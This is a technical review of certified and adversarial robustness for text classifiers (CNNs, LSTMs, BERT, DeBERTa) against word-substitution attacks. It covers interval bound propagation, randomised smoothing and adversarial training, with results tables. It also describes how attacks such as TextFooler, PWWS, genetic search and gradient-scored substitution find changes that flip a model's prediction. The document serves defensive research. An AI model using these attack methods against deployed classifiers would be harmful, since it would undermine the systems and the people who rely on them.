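Interval bound propagation, or IBP, replaces every number inside a network with an interval that is certain to contain it. Researchers used it on image classifiers before applying it to text. For text, it starts with the word embeddings. If a word has five permitted forms, the first number of its embedding has five possible values, and the interval runs from the smallest to the largest. Doing this for all the numbers gives a box around the five embeddings. The network then computes with intervals, layer by layer, to get an interval for the final score. If a score above zero means "positive" and the interval for a positive review lies entirely above zero, no permitted substitution can change the answer.

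Each operation in the network needs its own rule. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds a constant, z = a·x + b. The result is largest when every input with a positive weight is at the top of its interval and every input with a negative weight is at the bottom. If ℓ and u are the lower and upper ends of the input intervals, this gives:

centre = a·(ℓ + u)/2 + b

half-width = |a|·(u − ℓ)/2

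If z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [1, 2], then the interval for z has centre −2.5 and half-width 2.5, so z lies in [−5, 0]. For a function that never falls as its input rises, such as one that squashes a number into a fixed range, applying the function to both ends of the interval gives the output bounds. These two rules are enough for a simple convolutional network.

LSTMs and attention layers also multiply uncertain numbers by each other, for which Jia and colleagues derived new rules. The extremes of a product always occur at the ends of the two intervals, so four multiplications are enough. For [1, 2] and [−1, 3], the four products are −1, 3, −2 and 6, and the result is [−2, 6]. An attention score is a sum of such products. The softmax that follows gives position c its largest weight when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

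largest weight = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ exp(ℓⱼ)), summing over the other positions j

Swapping the upper and lower bounds of the scores gives the smallest weight. With two positions whose scores both lie in [0, 1], each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73.

### Why the intervals become too wide

The rules never make an interval too narrow, but they often make it too wide, because they treat numbers as unrelated even when those numbers are computed from the same value. If x lies in [0, 1], so does 1 − x, and the product rule bounds x(1 − x) by [0, 1]. The true range is [0, 0.25]. The product could reach 1 only if x were 1 in the first factor and 0 in the second.

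A GRU contains almost this expression, since its new state is (1 − z)h + z h̃. Suppose the old state h and the candidate h̃ are both 0.5, and the gate z can take any value in [0, 1], depending on the substitute. The new state is then 0.5 whatever the value of z, but IBP bounds each term separately by [0, 0.5] and therefore their sum by [0, 1]. If the candidate stays at 0.5, the second word widens this to [0, 1.5], and every further word adds another 0.5 to the upper bound. After 200 words, the upper bound is 100.5, although the true state is still 0.5.

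An LSTM has the same problem, since its gates and its new content all depend on the same word and previous state. But a recurrent layer can keep its intervals narrow if it learns gates that change little when words are substituted. In the GRU example, if the gate can only vary between 0.4 and 0.6, the interval never extends beyond [0.33, 0.75], however long the text.

Attention loosens the bounds for a different reason, which is that IBP ignores the constraint that the softmax weights add up to 1. If both positions in the softmax example have a value of 1, their weighted average must be 1, but IBP gives [0.54, 1.46]. A convolutional layer has fixed weights, and an altered word passes through the same few steps wherever it appears in the review, so the bounds have fewer opportunities to loosen.

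### Training on the upper bound

For a network trained in the ordinary way, the intervals are usually too wide to prove anything. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their networks to have narrow ones, by minimising a mixture of two losses:

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss

Interval bound propagation (IBP) supplies the upper bound. During training, κ rises to at most 0.8 for film reviews, and the boxes around the embeddings grow from zero to full size over 20 to 50 passes through the data. Using full-sized boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy on validation reviews from 72.5% to 67.6% for a convolutional network and from 62.5% to 43.7% for an LSTM.

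The boxes also loosen the bounds by including points that match none of the allowed words. Suppose a word and its only substitute have the embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1). A layer that subtracts the second number from the first gives 0 for both, but the box around them also contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), so IBP returns [−1, 1]. To reduce this problem, Jia and colleagues passed the pretrained embeddings through an extra learned layer before drawing the boxes. Without that layer, they could not get the convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy on validation reviews.

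Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) is certified training rather than adversarial training, because it never constructs an attacked review. IBP computes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which an attack can underestimate. A low bound proves that the model is robust on that review, but if the bound is loose, training penalises the model for errors that no substitution could cause. Jia and colleagues did not try adversarial training, because searching for substitutes at every step would have been too slow. Certified training took two to four times as long as ordinary training.

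### Convolution ahead of recurrence

Jia and colleagues compared a convolutional network (CNN), a bidirectional LSTM and a bag-of-words model on IMDB film reviews. The bag-of-words model averages the word embeddings and so ignores word order. The CNN and LSTM also averaged their outputs over the review. Jia and colleagues removed every word outside the 50,000-word vocabulary because these words had no substitutes, and a model could have appeared robust merely by relying on them.

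The attack on 1,000 test reviews used a genetic algorithm, which kept 60 altered versions of each review and changed and combined them over 40 rounds. The table gives accuracy under this attack and then certified accuracy, in percent. Random augmentation means ordinary training with four randomly altered copies of each review added to the data.

| Model | Standard training | Random augmentation | Certified training |
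|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| CNN | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |

After standard training, changing "found" to "discovered" in a sentence about a terrible film made the CNN classify the review as positive. After certified training, its robust accuracy on 1,000 reviews is between 74.2% and 75.0%, a difference of eight reviews. Computing the certificates for all the reviews took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

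Training for the guarantee lowered the CNN's clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. The CNN trained this way reached only 86% on its unaltered training reviews, less than the ordinary CNN achieved on test reviews, and making the network larger did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds or better optimisation might help.

When attacked, the certified CNN mostly made errors on reviews where it had been unsure from the start. It had given the correct answer a probability above 70% before only 14% of these errors, compared with 92% of the ordinary CNN's errors. Attacks on the certified CNN either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed.

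The evidence on attention comes from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for textual entailment. Decomposable attention, a model that compares each word of one sentence with each word of the other, had 73.7% accuracy under attack and 72.4% certified accuracy. A bag-of-words model had 75.0% and 72.7%. Each model's robust accuracy lies between its two scores. These ranges overlap, so the results don't show which model is more robust, but attention brought no visible benefit. The attacker could change only one of the two sentences, and the attention model had no self-attention within a sentence.

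The convolutional model beats the bag of words, which ignores word order, and the bag of words beats the LSTM. On attacked Arabic reviews, recurrence did better than convolution.

### Does the order come from the layers or from the bounds?

The CNN that Jia and colleagues trained is more robust to these substitutions than their LSTM. The LSTM's robust accuracy is at most 64.7%, because the attack found errors on the other reviews, and the CNN's is at least 74.2%, because that is proven. The difference of at least 9.5 points exceeds the largest possible margin of sampling error for 1,000 reviews, about 6 points. Jia and colleagues suspected that IBP is loose for recurrent networks because of their long chains of computation, but loose bounds at test time can't explain the gap.

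A loose bound could still have hurt the LSTM during training. If the upper bound greatly exaggerates the LSTM's worst-case loss, training can lower the bound only by making the model less sensitive to words in general, which makes it a worse classifier. The other columns of the table are consistent with this explanation. Without IBP in training, the CNN led the LSTM under attack by only 1.0 point after standard training and 2.2 points with random augmentation.

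A later paper, *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025), provides similar evidence. It compares the accuracy of a CNN and a bidirectional LSTM under three attacks, with several defences. With IBP training, the CNN led on IMDB by about 8 points under every attack. With the four other defences, the LSTM's accuracy ranged from 0.3 points below the CNN's to 9.3 points above it. If recurrent layers were generally weaker, that weakness should have appeared with the other defences too.

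IBP training also reduced clean accuracy more for the LSTM than for the CNN. In the same results, the LSTM fell from 89.1% to 77.6% on IMDB and the CNN from 89.7% to 81.7%. On Yahoo! Answers, where models sort questions into ten topics, the LSTM lost 20.4 points and the CNN 9.5. One of the attacks then lowered accuracy by a further 7.0 points for the LSTM and 8.2 for the CNN, so the CNN's lead under that attack comes entirely from its higher clean accuracy. This pattern would be expected if a loose bound had made the LSTM too insensitive to words.

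The training settings may have contributed as well. Jia and colleagues expanded the boxes over 40 passes for the CNN but only 20 for the LSTM, and the paper gives a single result for each model. (They tuned the settings on validation reviews, so a longer schedule may not have helped.)

Recurrent networks can be certified on some tasks. Jia and colleagues also built a toy task in which an LSTM had to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while the attacker could replace everything in between with any words. The LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences. To succeed, it had to carry the first word in its state and ignore the words in between, which keeps the intervals narrow. But the sequences had at most ten words, and the LSTM needed 50 passes of ordinary training first. In a film review, almost any word might matter, so a model cannot ignore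 most of them.

The CNN's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how well convolution suits IBP. Someone who needs this kind of certificate has a good reason to choose a CNN, but the result is much weaker evidence about which layer to choose for other defences.

### Tighter bounds for LSTMs and transformers

IBP bounds each number in the network between two constants. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) instead uses two linear functions of the network's inputs, one always below the number and one always above it. These functions preserve how each number depends on the inputs, so errors can cancel. In the first step of the GRU example, the two terms become 0.5 − 0.5z and 0.5z, which sum to exactly 0.5. For a small network worked through by hand in the paper, IBP placed the output between −56 and 32, while the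 best linear method placed it between −42 and 24.3.

"Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond" introduces software that automatically derives guaranteed bounds on the output of almost any network. The paper uses it to certify transformers, which earlier software for certified training could not handle. It tests an LSTM and a transformer on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, against an attacker who can replace up to six words. To find the worst replacements, the method goes through the sentence once and records the worst total effect on the bound for each number of replacements so far, from zero to six.

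The table gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy for six replacements, in percent. The last two rows are averages over five training runs.

| Training | Bounds | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | IBP | 84.9 / 0.6 | 82.0 / 0.6 |
| Ordinary | Linear | 84.9 / 0 | 82.0 / 38.7 |
| Certified | IBP | 79.8 / 76.2 | 78.4 / 76.6 |
| Certified | IBP with linear bounds for the final score | 79.4 / 76.6 | 78.5 / 77.4 |

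After ordinary training, the linear bounds certified 38.7% of sentences for the transformer and none for the LSTM. This shows that linear bounds stay useful through this transformer's layers but not through the LSTM's recurrence. It does not show that self-attention is naturally more robust, because with no sentences certified, the LSTM's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 84.9%, and Xu and colleagues do not report an attack that would narrow this range. The same transformer had a certified accuracy of only 0.6% with IBP, so an ordinarily trained model's certified accuracy can depend mostly on how the bounds are computed.

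Certified training removed nearly all of the difference between the transformer and the LSTM. The transformer led by 0.8 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 1.4 points across the LSTM's five runs. The transformer's own five runs had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. When Xu and colleagues trained the models against a single replacement and tested them against six, the LSTM led by 78.6% to 77.1%, though each figure comes from one run.

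The LSTM did much better here than on IMDB, where it had trailed both other models. Shorter texts may be one reason, since intervals can widen at each step and a sentence has far fewer steps than a 200-word review. Xu and colleagues did not test a CNN on this task, so their results cannot confirm its lead.

### A certificate that ignores the layers

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses randomised smoothing, which needs only a model's predictions and so avoids having to bound each layer. The method replaces every word in a review with a random word from a set of up to 100 related words, runs the model on the result, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent prediction. The certificate applies to that prediction, not to the model's prediction on the original text.

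The proof rests on how much the sets overlap. Suppose an attacker replaces "film" with "movie". If the random replacements for "movie" come from the same set as those for "film", the vote is unaffected. If the sets share only 99% of their words, the vote shares can move slightly. Let qᵢ be the smallest overlap between the set for word i and the set for any of its permitted substitutes. For an attacker who may replace every word, no answer's share of the votes can change by more than

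q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where n is the number of words. The certificate holds if the correct answer leads the runner-up by more than 2q. With ten words at 99% overlap and complete overlap for all the others, q is about 0.10, so the correct answer needs a lead of about 19 percentage points. With 215 words at 99%, q would be 0.88 and no lead would be large enough.

The method works on long reviews because many words have identical sets. Ye and colleagues built the sets by following chains of synonyms, much as Jia and colleagues had when trying to merge words, but kept only the closest 100 words. All words in a chain of 100 or fewer get the same set, so swapping them doesn't change the vote. The limit keeps the sets for words in longer chains from growing too large. When Ye and colleagues raised it to 1,000 for a CNN on IMDB, clean accuracy fell from 88.1% to 67.5%. With a limit of 20, clean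 accuracy was 88.5%, but certified accuracy dropped from 81.2% to 65.6% because the sets overlapped less.

At the limit of 100, certified accuracy on IMDB was 81.2% for the CNN, 82.0% for a CNN that reads characters instead of words, and 87.4% for BERT. An ordinary BERT had a clean accuracy of 91%, but only 20.1% under TextFooler. Ye and colleagues measured 79.7% for the IBP method of Jia and colleagues with a CNN. The original figure was 74.2%, but the two are not comparable because they were measured with different synonym lists. Amazon reviews were a much harder task for both methods, with certified accuracy of 24.9% for smoothing and 14.0% for IBP.

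Because q depends only on the words and the lists, the threshold for a given review is the same for every model. BERT's lead of about six points over the CNN therefore means it gave the right answer more consistently when words were replaced at random. Pretraining could easily explain this, since Ye and colleagues trained only BERT's top layer on the task. They also proved that the bound on the vote shares cannot be tightened without more information about the model. So even if a layer limits the effect of the worst substitution, the guarantee from smoothing can't reflect that. Ye and colleagues did not test an LSTM.

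Smoothing estimates the vote shares from a finite number of samples, so its guarantee holds with high probability (99%, for example) rather than with certainty. Each certificate also requires many runs of the model. Like IBP, smoothing covers only the substitutes on the defender's lists, so the guarantee does not apply if an attacker uses a different thesaurus or adds or deletes a word.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

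Smoothing has since moved on to large language models. *CluCERT* (2025) gives a certificate for models that classify text when the attacker may replace at most d of its n words. The method keeps s words at random and builds the model's input from those alone. If none of the replaced words is among them, the original text and the attacked one produce the same input. The chance of this is at least

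C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. With 100 words, 5 replacements and 10 kept words, it is about 58%. As in the work of Ye and colleagues, this quantity depends on the text and the attacker and contains nothing about the model's layers.

Bouri and Saoud analyze the layers directly, computing a matrix M whose entries are upper limits on how fast each output can change with each input, anywhere in the permitted range. If the inputs change by δ, output i can change by at most Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|. During training, they add the sum of all the entries to the loss. Each architecture needs its own formula for the limits. For a convolution, the limits come from the largest filter weights, while those for an LSTM also involve the gates and their slopes.

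The 84.3% that the paper calls "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB is accuracy under a single attack. The experiments do not check the bound for individual test reviews, so they do not measure certified accuracy as Jia and colleagues use the term. The same models scored 76% to 78% under two other attacks, which used different synonym lists.

In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) added a limit on second derivatives, which describe how quickly the slope changes. They report that this raised "certified robust accuracy" by up to 23.4 points, again measured by attacks. Their CNN scored 92.3% under one attack on IMDB, higher than its clean accuracy of 79.4%, because they attacked only reviews that the model had already classified correctly. Over all reviews, the score corresponds to about 73%.

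The same conversion changes the comparison with their earlier method. Under an attack that replaces words with WordNet synonyms, the new CNN still correctly classifies 80.3% of the reviews it originally got right, or about 64% of all reviews. The new LSTM correctly classifies about 76% of all reviews. The 2025 paper reports 76.3% for the earlier CNN and 76.8% for the earlier LSTM, and its definition of accuracy under attack does not exclude reviews the model had already misclassified. If those figures cover all reviews, the second-derivative limit made the CNN considerably less accurate under this attack and did not help the LSTM.

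The theory also has a gap for recurrent models, because Bouri and colleagues computed the LSTM's limits only for the last step in each direction. A word in the middle of a review reaches that step through a long series of earlier states, and a limit on the last step does not bound how far those states can move. For CNNs, the difficulty is the activation function. The usual one, ReLU, consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and the added penalty has nothing to reduce. To use the method, Bouri and colleagues had to replace ReLU with the smooth function tanh.

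## One defence applied to several text architectures

Adversarial training allows a more even comparison of architectures than certified training, because it doesn't depend on how well each layer suits the bounds. The comparison is only fair if researchers train every model in the same way and then attack it with a proper search. Three studies from 2019 to 2022 applied one defence to both recurrent and convolutional text classifiers, and two of them included BERT. The ranking of the architectures changed with the dataset, the attack and the details of the training loss. The most consistent result is that LSTMs resisted attack better than CNNs after plain adversarial training, in which the model learns from original and altered texts together. When researchers added a term to the loss that made the model treat the two versions alike, the LSTM's lead mostly disappeared.

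### Making substituted words equally important

A model can classify an altered review correctly while relying on the wrong word. *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness* (Chen and Ji, 2022) gives an example where a model relies on "clever" in a positive review but on the neutral word "cinema" in the altered version. Both predictions are correct, but the next attack may exploit this reliance on "cinema".

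Their method, FLAT (feature-level adversarial training), gives every word an importance φ between 0 and 1. A small network computes φ from the word's embedding alone, so a word has the same importance in every sentence. During training, a random mask keeps each word with probability φ and blanks it out otherwise. At test time the model multiplies each embedding by φ. Training minimises

loss on original + loss on altered text + γ Σᵢ |φ(xᵢ) − φ(x′ᵢ)|

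where the sum runs over the replaced words xᵢ and their substitutes x′ᵢ. A further term, with weight β, rewards randomness in the masks. It keeps the importance of most words near 0.5, so that only a few words can rise close to 1 or fall close to 0.

Suppose "fantastic" has an importance of 0.9 and "marvelous" 0.3. Replacing "fantastic" with "marvelous" would remove much of the evidence that a review is positive. The consistency term adds 0.6γ to the loss, so training brings the two values closer. Because a word has the same importance in every sentence, this should also help in reviews that the attack never altered.

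Chen and Ji first trained each model normally, then attacked its training texts and trained it on the originals and the successful attacks. They repeated the attack and retraining three to five times, always attacking the latest version of the model. They used the same number of rounds for plain adversarial training. An LSTM trained with FLAT on short film reviews had 17.8% accuracy under TextFooler. Its accuracy was 10.0% without the consistency term and 8.2% without the reward for randomness.

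With neither term it was 8.4%. In that case the masks stayed close to 1, so the procedure was almost the same as plain adversarial training, which scored 12.4%. A four-point gap between nearly identical procedures suggests that small differences in the results below mean little.

### Four architectures on four tasks

The four tasks were SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (whole film reviews), AG News (news topics) and TREC (questions sorted into six types). The models were an LSTM, a CNN, BERT and DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. The two attacks were TextFooler and PWWS. PWWS takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary and chooses replacements by combining how important each word is with how much its substitute harms the model's prediction.

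Each cell gives accuracy in percent after ordinary training, plain adversarial training and FLAT, in that order. Training and testing used the same attack, and the clean rows are for models trained against TextFooler.

| Model and test | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, clean | 84.4 / 82.3 / 84.8 | 88.0 / 88.8 / 89.2 | 91.1 / 90.3 / 91.0 | 90.8 / 87.6 / 91.0 |
| CNN, clean | 84.2 / 82.2 / 83.1 | 88.6 / 88.8 / 88.9 | 91.3 / 91.0 / 91.6 | 91.2 / 89.2 / 89.2 |
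| BERT, clean | 91.3 / 91.4 / 91.5 | 91.7 / 92.5 / 92.8 | 93.6 / 90.3 / 94.1 | 97.4 / 96.0 / 96.2 |
| DeBERTa, clean | 94.2 / 94.4 / 94.3 | 93.8 / 92.9 / 94.3 | 93.6 / 92.8 / 94.3 | 96.4 / 95.6 / 96.4 |
| LSTM, TextFooler | 5.1 / 12.4 / 17.8 | 0.2 / 29.2 / 31.4 | 45.0 / 48.4 / 54.2 | 44.4 / 51.2 / 55.2 |
| CNN, TextFooler | 2.0 / 2.5 / 37.1 | 3.7 / 16.0 / 32.6 | 8.7 / 15.8 / 25.2 | 45.2 / 52.6 / 62.2 |
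| BERT, TextFooler | 4.7 / 5.6 / 12.4 | 3.8 / 23.3 / 28.4 | 11.8 / 30.7 / 32.3 | 37.6 / 40.0 / 55.0 |
| DeBERTa, TextFooler | 5.2 / 8.0 / 11.6 | 2.8 / 8.4 / 24.6 | 12.1 / 25.7 / 31.6 | 39.0 / 42.8 / 49.6 |
| LSTM, PWWS | 11.6 / 18.7 / 19.7 | 0.3 / 23.7 / 25.0 | 54.5 / 61.2 / 62.4 | 54.4 / 64.2 / 67.8 |
| CNN, PWWS | 8.3 / 12.6 / 14.8 | 4.4 / 20.6 / 20.7 | 18.9 / 33.2 / 71.4 | 54.2 / 63.0 / 65.6 |
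| BERT, PWWS | 11.7 / 14.4 / 14.6 | 7.1 / 18.3 / 25.1 | 32.3 / 33.4 / 49.2 | 51.6 / 65.2 / 68.2 |
| DeBERTa, PWWS | 14.2 / 15.2 / 23.2 | 7.0 / 18.7 / 26.6 | 31.3 / 53.0 / 55.1 | 52.8 / 63.6 / 66.4 |

FLAT beat plain adversarial training in all 32 comparisons under attack, with little drop in clean accuracy. The largest drop was 2.0 points, for the CNN on TREC.

After plain adversarial training, the LSTM had the highest attacked accuracy in six of the eight combinations of task and attack. It beat the CNN in seven of them, BERT in seven and DeBERTa in all eight. In the comparisons of ordinarily trained models, by contrast, BERT usually came first. Both transformers were more accurate than the LSTM on the unaltered texts of nearly every task, so clean accuracy was a poor guide to how the models ranked under attack.

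With FLAT, the LSTM beat the CNN in only four of the eight combinations of dataset and attack. The CNN came first in four, DeBERTa in two, and the LSTM and BERT in one each. Changing the attack alone could move the CNN between first and last place. On IMDB and TREC, it was first under TextFooler and last under PWWS, and on AG News the reverse was true.

Some individual scores are hard to explain by architecture. On SST-2, the CNN rose from 2.5% with plain adversarial training to 37.1% with FLAT. This CNN was trained against TextFooler, and it scored 42.6% under PWWS, one of six other attacks that Chen and Ji tested. A CNN with the same layers, trained with FLAT against PWWS, scored 14.8% under that attack, almost 28 points lower. For the other three models, the choice of training attack changed the score under PWWS by at most 1.4 points. Repeated runs might show whether the 42.6% was a lucky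 result, but the paper gives one score per model.

The LSTM's 45.0% on AG News after ordinary training is also odd. Jin and colleagues measured 3.8% for their LSTM under the same attack on the same dataset, while their 12.5% for BERT is close to the 11.8% here. Without AG News, the four ordinarily trained models average between 15.4% and 17.0% accuracy under TextFooler, so they hardly differ.

Chen and Ji also compared the words that most influenced each model's answers before and after an attack. For the CNN on SST-2 under TextFooler, the overlap between the top five words rose from 69% after ordinary training to 82% with FLAT. Plain adversarial training can make a model more accurate under attack but less consistent in which words it relies on. It raised the LSTM's accuracy on attacked TREC questions by 6.8 points, but the correlation between the rankings of words by influence before and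 after the attack fell from 0.62 to 0.51.

### A gradient attack fast enough to train with

Searching for substitutes is slow, which is why Chen and Ji attacked only 10,000 training texts for each of the two larger datasets. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, made the search cheap enough to attack texts throughout training with the model's current weights. Their attack scores each permitted substitute ŵ for a word w by

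(ŵ − w) · ∇J

where J is the loss and the gradient is taken with respect to the word's embedding. This estimates how much the substitution would raise the loss. If the gradient is (2, 1), for example, a substitute that moves the embedding by (0.3, 0.1) scores 0.7 and one that moves it by (0.1, 0.4) scores 0.6.

The attack makes the best single substitution in the text, checks the model's answer, and computes a new gradient if the answer is still correct. It may change up to a quarter of the words, and it replaces them only with near neighbours in embeddings that separate antonyms. The Arabic attack also used the gradient to choose replacements from a list of neighbours, but it replaced every word at once and never checked the result. On 200 news texts, attacking an LSTM took 29 seconds with the new method and 13 hours with IGA, a genetic algorithm that was the most damaging attack overall.

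The full defence, called ATFL, minimises the sum of half the loss on the original text, half the loss on the altered text, and a term that penalises differences between the model's output scores for the two. This consistency term applies to the final scores, whereas the one in FLAT applies to individual words.

Wang and colleagues trained a CNN, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM with ATFL and several other defences. The table gives clean accuracy on the whole AG News test set and accuracy on 200 texts under the IGA attack. Synonym encoding gives all synonyms the same representation before they enter the model. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that works well on images.

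| Training | CNN | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3 / 30.0 | 92.6 / 26.5 | 92.5 / 25.5 |
| Plain adversarial | 92.3 / 75.0 | 92.6 / 83.0 | 92.8 / 86.0 |
| ATFL | 91.8 / 88.0 | 92.0 / 88.0 | 92.1 / 87.5 |
| TRADES | 92.1 / 29.0 | 91.9 / 24.0 | 92.4 / 29.0 |
| Synonym encoding | 89.7 / 80.0 | 90.9 / 85.5 | 91.4 / 87.5 |
| Interval bounds (IBP) | 89.4 / 86.0 | 86.3 / 79.5 | 89.1 / 79.0 |

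The CNN was slightly ahead after ordinary training, 8 to 11 points behind after plain adversarial training, and level with the others after ATFL. Synonym encoding favoured the recurrent models, while IBP favoured the CNN, as it did in Jia and colleagues' work on certified training. With 200 texts, the margin of error for a score of 88% is about 4.5 points, so the small differences in the table are not reliable. But after plain adversarial training, both recurrent models beat the CNN under all five attacks.

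This lead is better evidence for recurrence than the Arabic results are. Three of the five attacks, including IGA, search using only the model's outputs and keep changes that lower its confidence in the right answer, so they are unlikely to correct its errors. No model in the table scored higher under attack than on the same 200 texts unaltered. But the study tests plain adversarial training on only one dataset and gives one result for each model.

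For these classifiers, the defence mattered far more than the architecture. The LSTM's accuracy under attack ranged from 24.0% to 88.0% depending on the training method. For any one method in the table, the three architectures differed by at most 11 percentage points.

### A generator that learns to attack

In *LexicalAT*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2019) trained a second network to produce the attacks. This generator, a bidirectional LSTM, chooses one of five actions for each word in a sentence. It can leave the word alone or use WordNet to replace it with a synonym, a more general word, a more specific one, or another word under the same general term, such as "wolf" for "fox". The generator is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the fall in the classifier's log probability for the correct label. The classifier trains on both the original and the altered sentence.

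The method raised clean accuracy for all three kinds of classifier on four sets of reviews. The average gain was 0.7 percentage points for an LSTM, 0.8 for a CNN and 0.4 for the large version of BERT. Some gains were tiny, such as BERT's 0.11 points on the RT film reviews, which is about one review out of 1,089.

The gains also depended on which actions were allowed. Xu and colleagues tried all the actions together, then left out one kind of replacement at a time. Five of the six main results for the LSTM and the CNN on the three film review datasets match the best of these five settings. With every action allowed, the CNN's clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points on SST-2 and 1.0 on RT. Unless they picked the settings on separate validation data, the reported gains are somewhat inflated.

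They measured attacked accuracy only for the LSTM and the CNN. They trained one generator against each model to alter the test sentences, then tested both models on both sets. On SST-2, the defence raised the LSTM's accuracy on its own generator's sentences from 69.9% to 76.4%, and the CNN's from 68.0% to 76.3%. Each defended model did better than the other on its own generator's sentences, presumably because it had trained against that generator. Averaged over both sets, the two defended models differed by less than one point on each of the three datasets, with the LSTM ahead on one and the CNN on two. The LSTM's lead in the other two studies doesn't appear here, though this attack was much milder than TextFooler.

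Xu and colleagues also concluded that some weaknesses are specific to one architecture, because each classifier gained more clean accuracy from its own generator than from the other classifier's. The differences on SST-2 were 0.2 and 0.4 points, or about four and seven sentences out of 1,821, which are too small to support the claim.

### Level, gain and percentage drop

The next table gives average scores for the three defences. FLAT's scores are averaged over the four tasks, ATFL's over the three datasets that Wang and colleagues used, and LexicalAT's over the three film review datasets that have attacked scores. Only rows with the same defence and attack are comparable, because the limits on the attacks differ.

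| Defence and attack | Model | Attacked accuracy, before → after | Gain | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAT, TextFooler | LSTM | 23.7 → 39.6 | +16.0 | +0.4 |
| FLAT, TextFooler | CNN | 14.9 → 39.3 | +24.4 | −0.6 |
| FLAT, TextFooler | BERT | 14.5 → 32.0 | +17.5 | +0.1 |
| FLAT, TextFooler | DeBERTa | 14.8 → 29.4 | +14.6 | +0.3 |
| FLAT, PWWS | LSTM | 30.2 → 43.7 | +13.5 | +0.1 |
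| FLAT, PWWS | CNN | 21.4 → 43.1 | +21.7 | −0.7 |
| FLAT, PWWS | BERT | 25.7 → 39.3 | +13.6 | 0.0 |
| FLAT, PWWS | DeBERTa | 26.3 → 42.8 | +16.5 | +0.2 |
| ATFL, IGA | CNN | 23.3 → 82.8 | +59.5 | −0.7 |
| ATFL, IGA | LSTM | 23.5 → 84.5 | +61.0 | −0.5 |
| ATFL, IGA | Bidirectional LSTM | 23.2 → 83.5 | +60.3 | −0.5 |
| LexicalAT, own generator | LSTM | 58.0 → 62.2 | +4.2 | +0.9 |
| LexicalAT, own generator | CNN | 55.5 → 62.1 | +6.6 | +0.7 |

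By gain, the CNN benefited most from FLAT under both attacks. By the level it reached, it finished just behind the LSTM. A third measure is the percentage drop, which *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* defines as

1 − attacked accuracy / clean accuracy

These measures can put three different models first, as in this made-up example:

| Model | Clean accuracy after defence | Attacked, before → after | Gain | Percentage drop |
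|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 50 → 62 | 12 | 35% |
| B | 85 | 10 → 50 | 40 | 41% |
| C | 75 | 40 → 57 | 17 | 24% |

Model A has the highest accuracy under attack, B gains the most from the defence, and C loses the smallest share of its accuracy when attacked. B gains the most partly because it started so low, and C loses the least partly because its accuracy was lower before the attack. In the extreme case, a classifier that labels every review positive loses no accuracy, since no substitution changes its output.

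On TREC under the PWWS attack, BERT trained with FLAT had the highest attacked accuracy, 68.2%, and the largest gain. But it also had a larger percentage drop, 29% compared with 26% for both the LSTM and the CNN, because its clean accuracy was higher.

Someone choosing a model should look at both the level and clean accuracy. The gain measures what a defence adds to a particular model. The percentage drop is a closer measure of whether a layer limits the effect of altered words, if the models compared have similar clean accuracy.

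### Benchmarks with a fixed attack

Results from different papers rarely line up because the papers allow the attacker different things. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, proposed four limits for word substitution:

- The altered text must have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, as measured by a separate sentence-embedding model.
- Each word may have at most 50 candidate substitutes.
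- The attacker may change at most 30% of the words in a news text and 10% in a film review, which is much longer.
- The attacker may query the model at most 50 times per word of the text, or about 2,200 times for a news text of 44 words.

They raised the number of candidates until BERT's accuracy almost stopped falling. They also gave the defender a different synonym list from the attacker's. The smoothing method of Ye and colleagues scored 46.6% under TextFooler on AG News when the attacker and defender shared a list, and 31.8% when they did not. ATFL's high scores may be partly due to the same advantage, because its own attack used the same lists in training and testing.

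Li and colleagues compared ten existing defences and one of their own, all on BERT, so their ranking doesn't compare layer types. On AG News, accuracy under the TextFooler attack ranged from 19.1% without a defence to 51.5% with their own. Their defence moves the embeddings up the gradient for 30 steps without limiting the total distance. Under BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to choose substitute words, a defence that randomly hides words reached 49.5%, compared with 41.8% for theirs.

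The way a model's answers are reported can affect its measured robustness as much as its training does. The same smoothed BERT had 31.8% accuracy under TextFooler when its scores were averaged over many altered copies of the text, and 78.6% when each copy's predicted label was counted as a vote. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the vote counts, which barely move when the attacker changes one word and so provide little information to guide the search. An architecture whose outputs are naturally more extreme could look robust for a similar reason.

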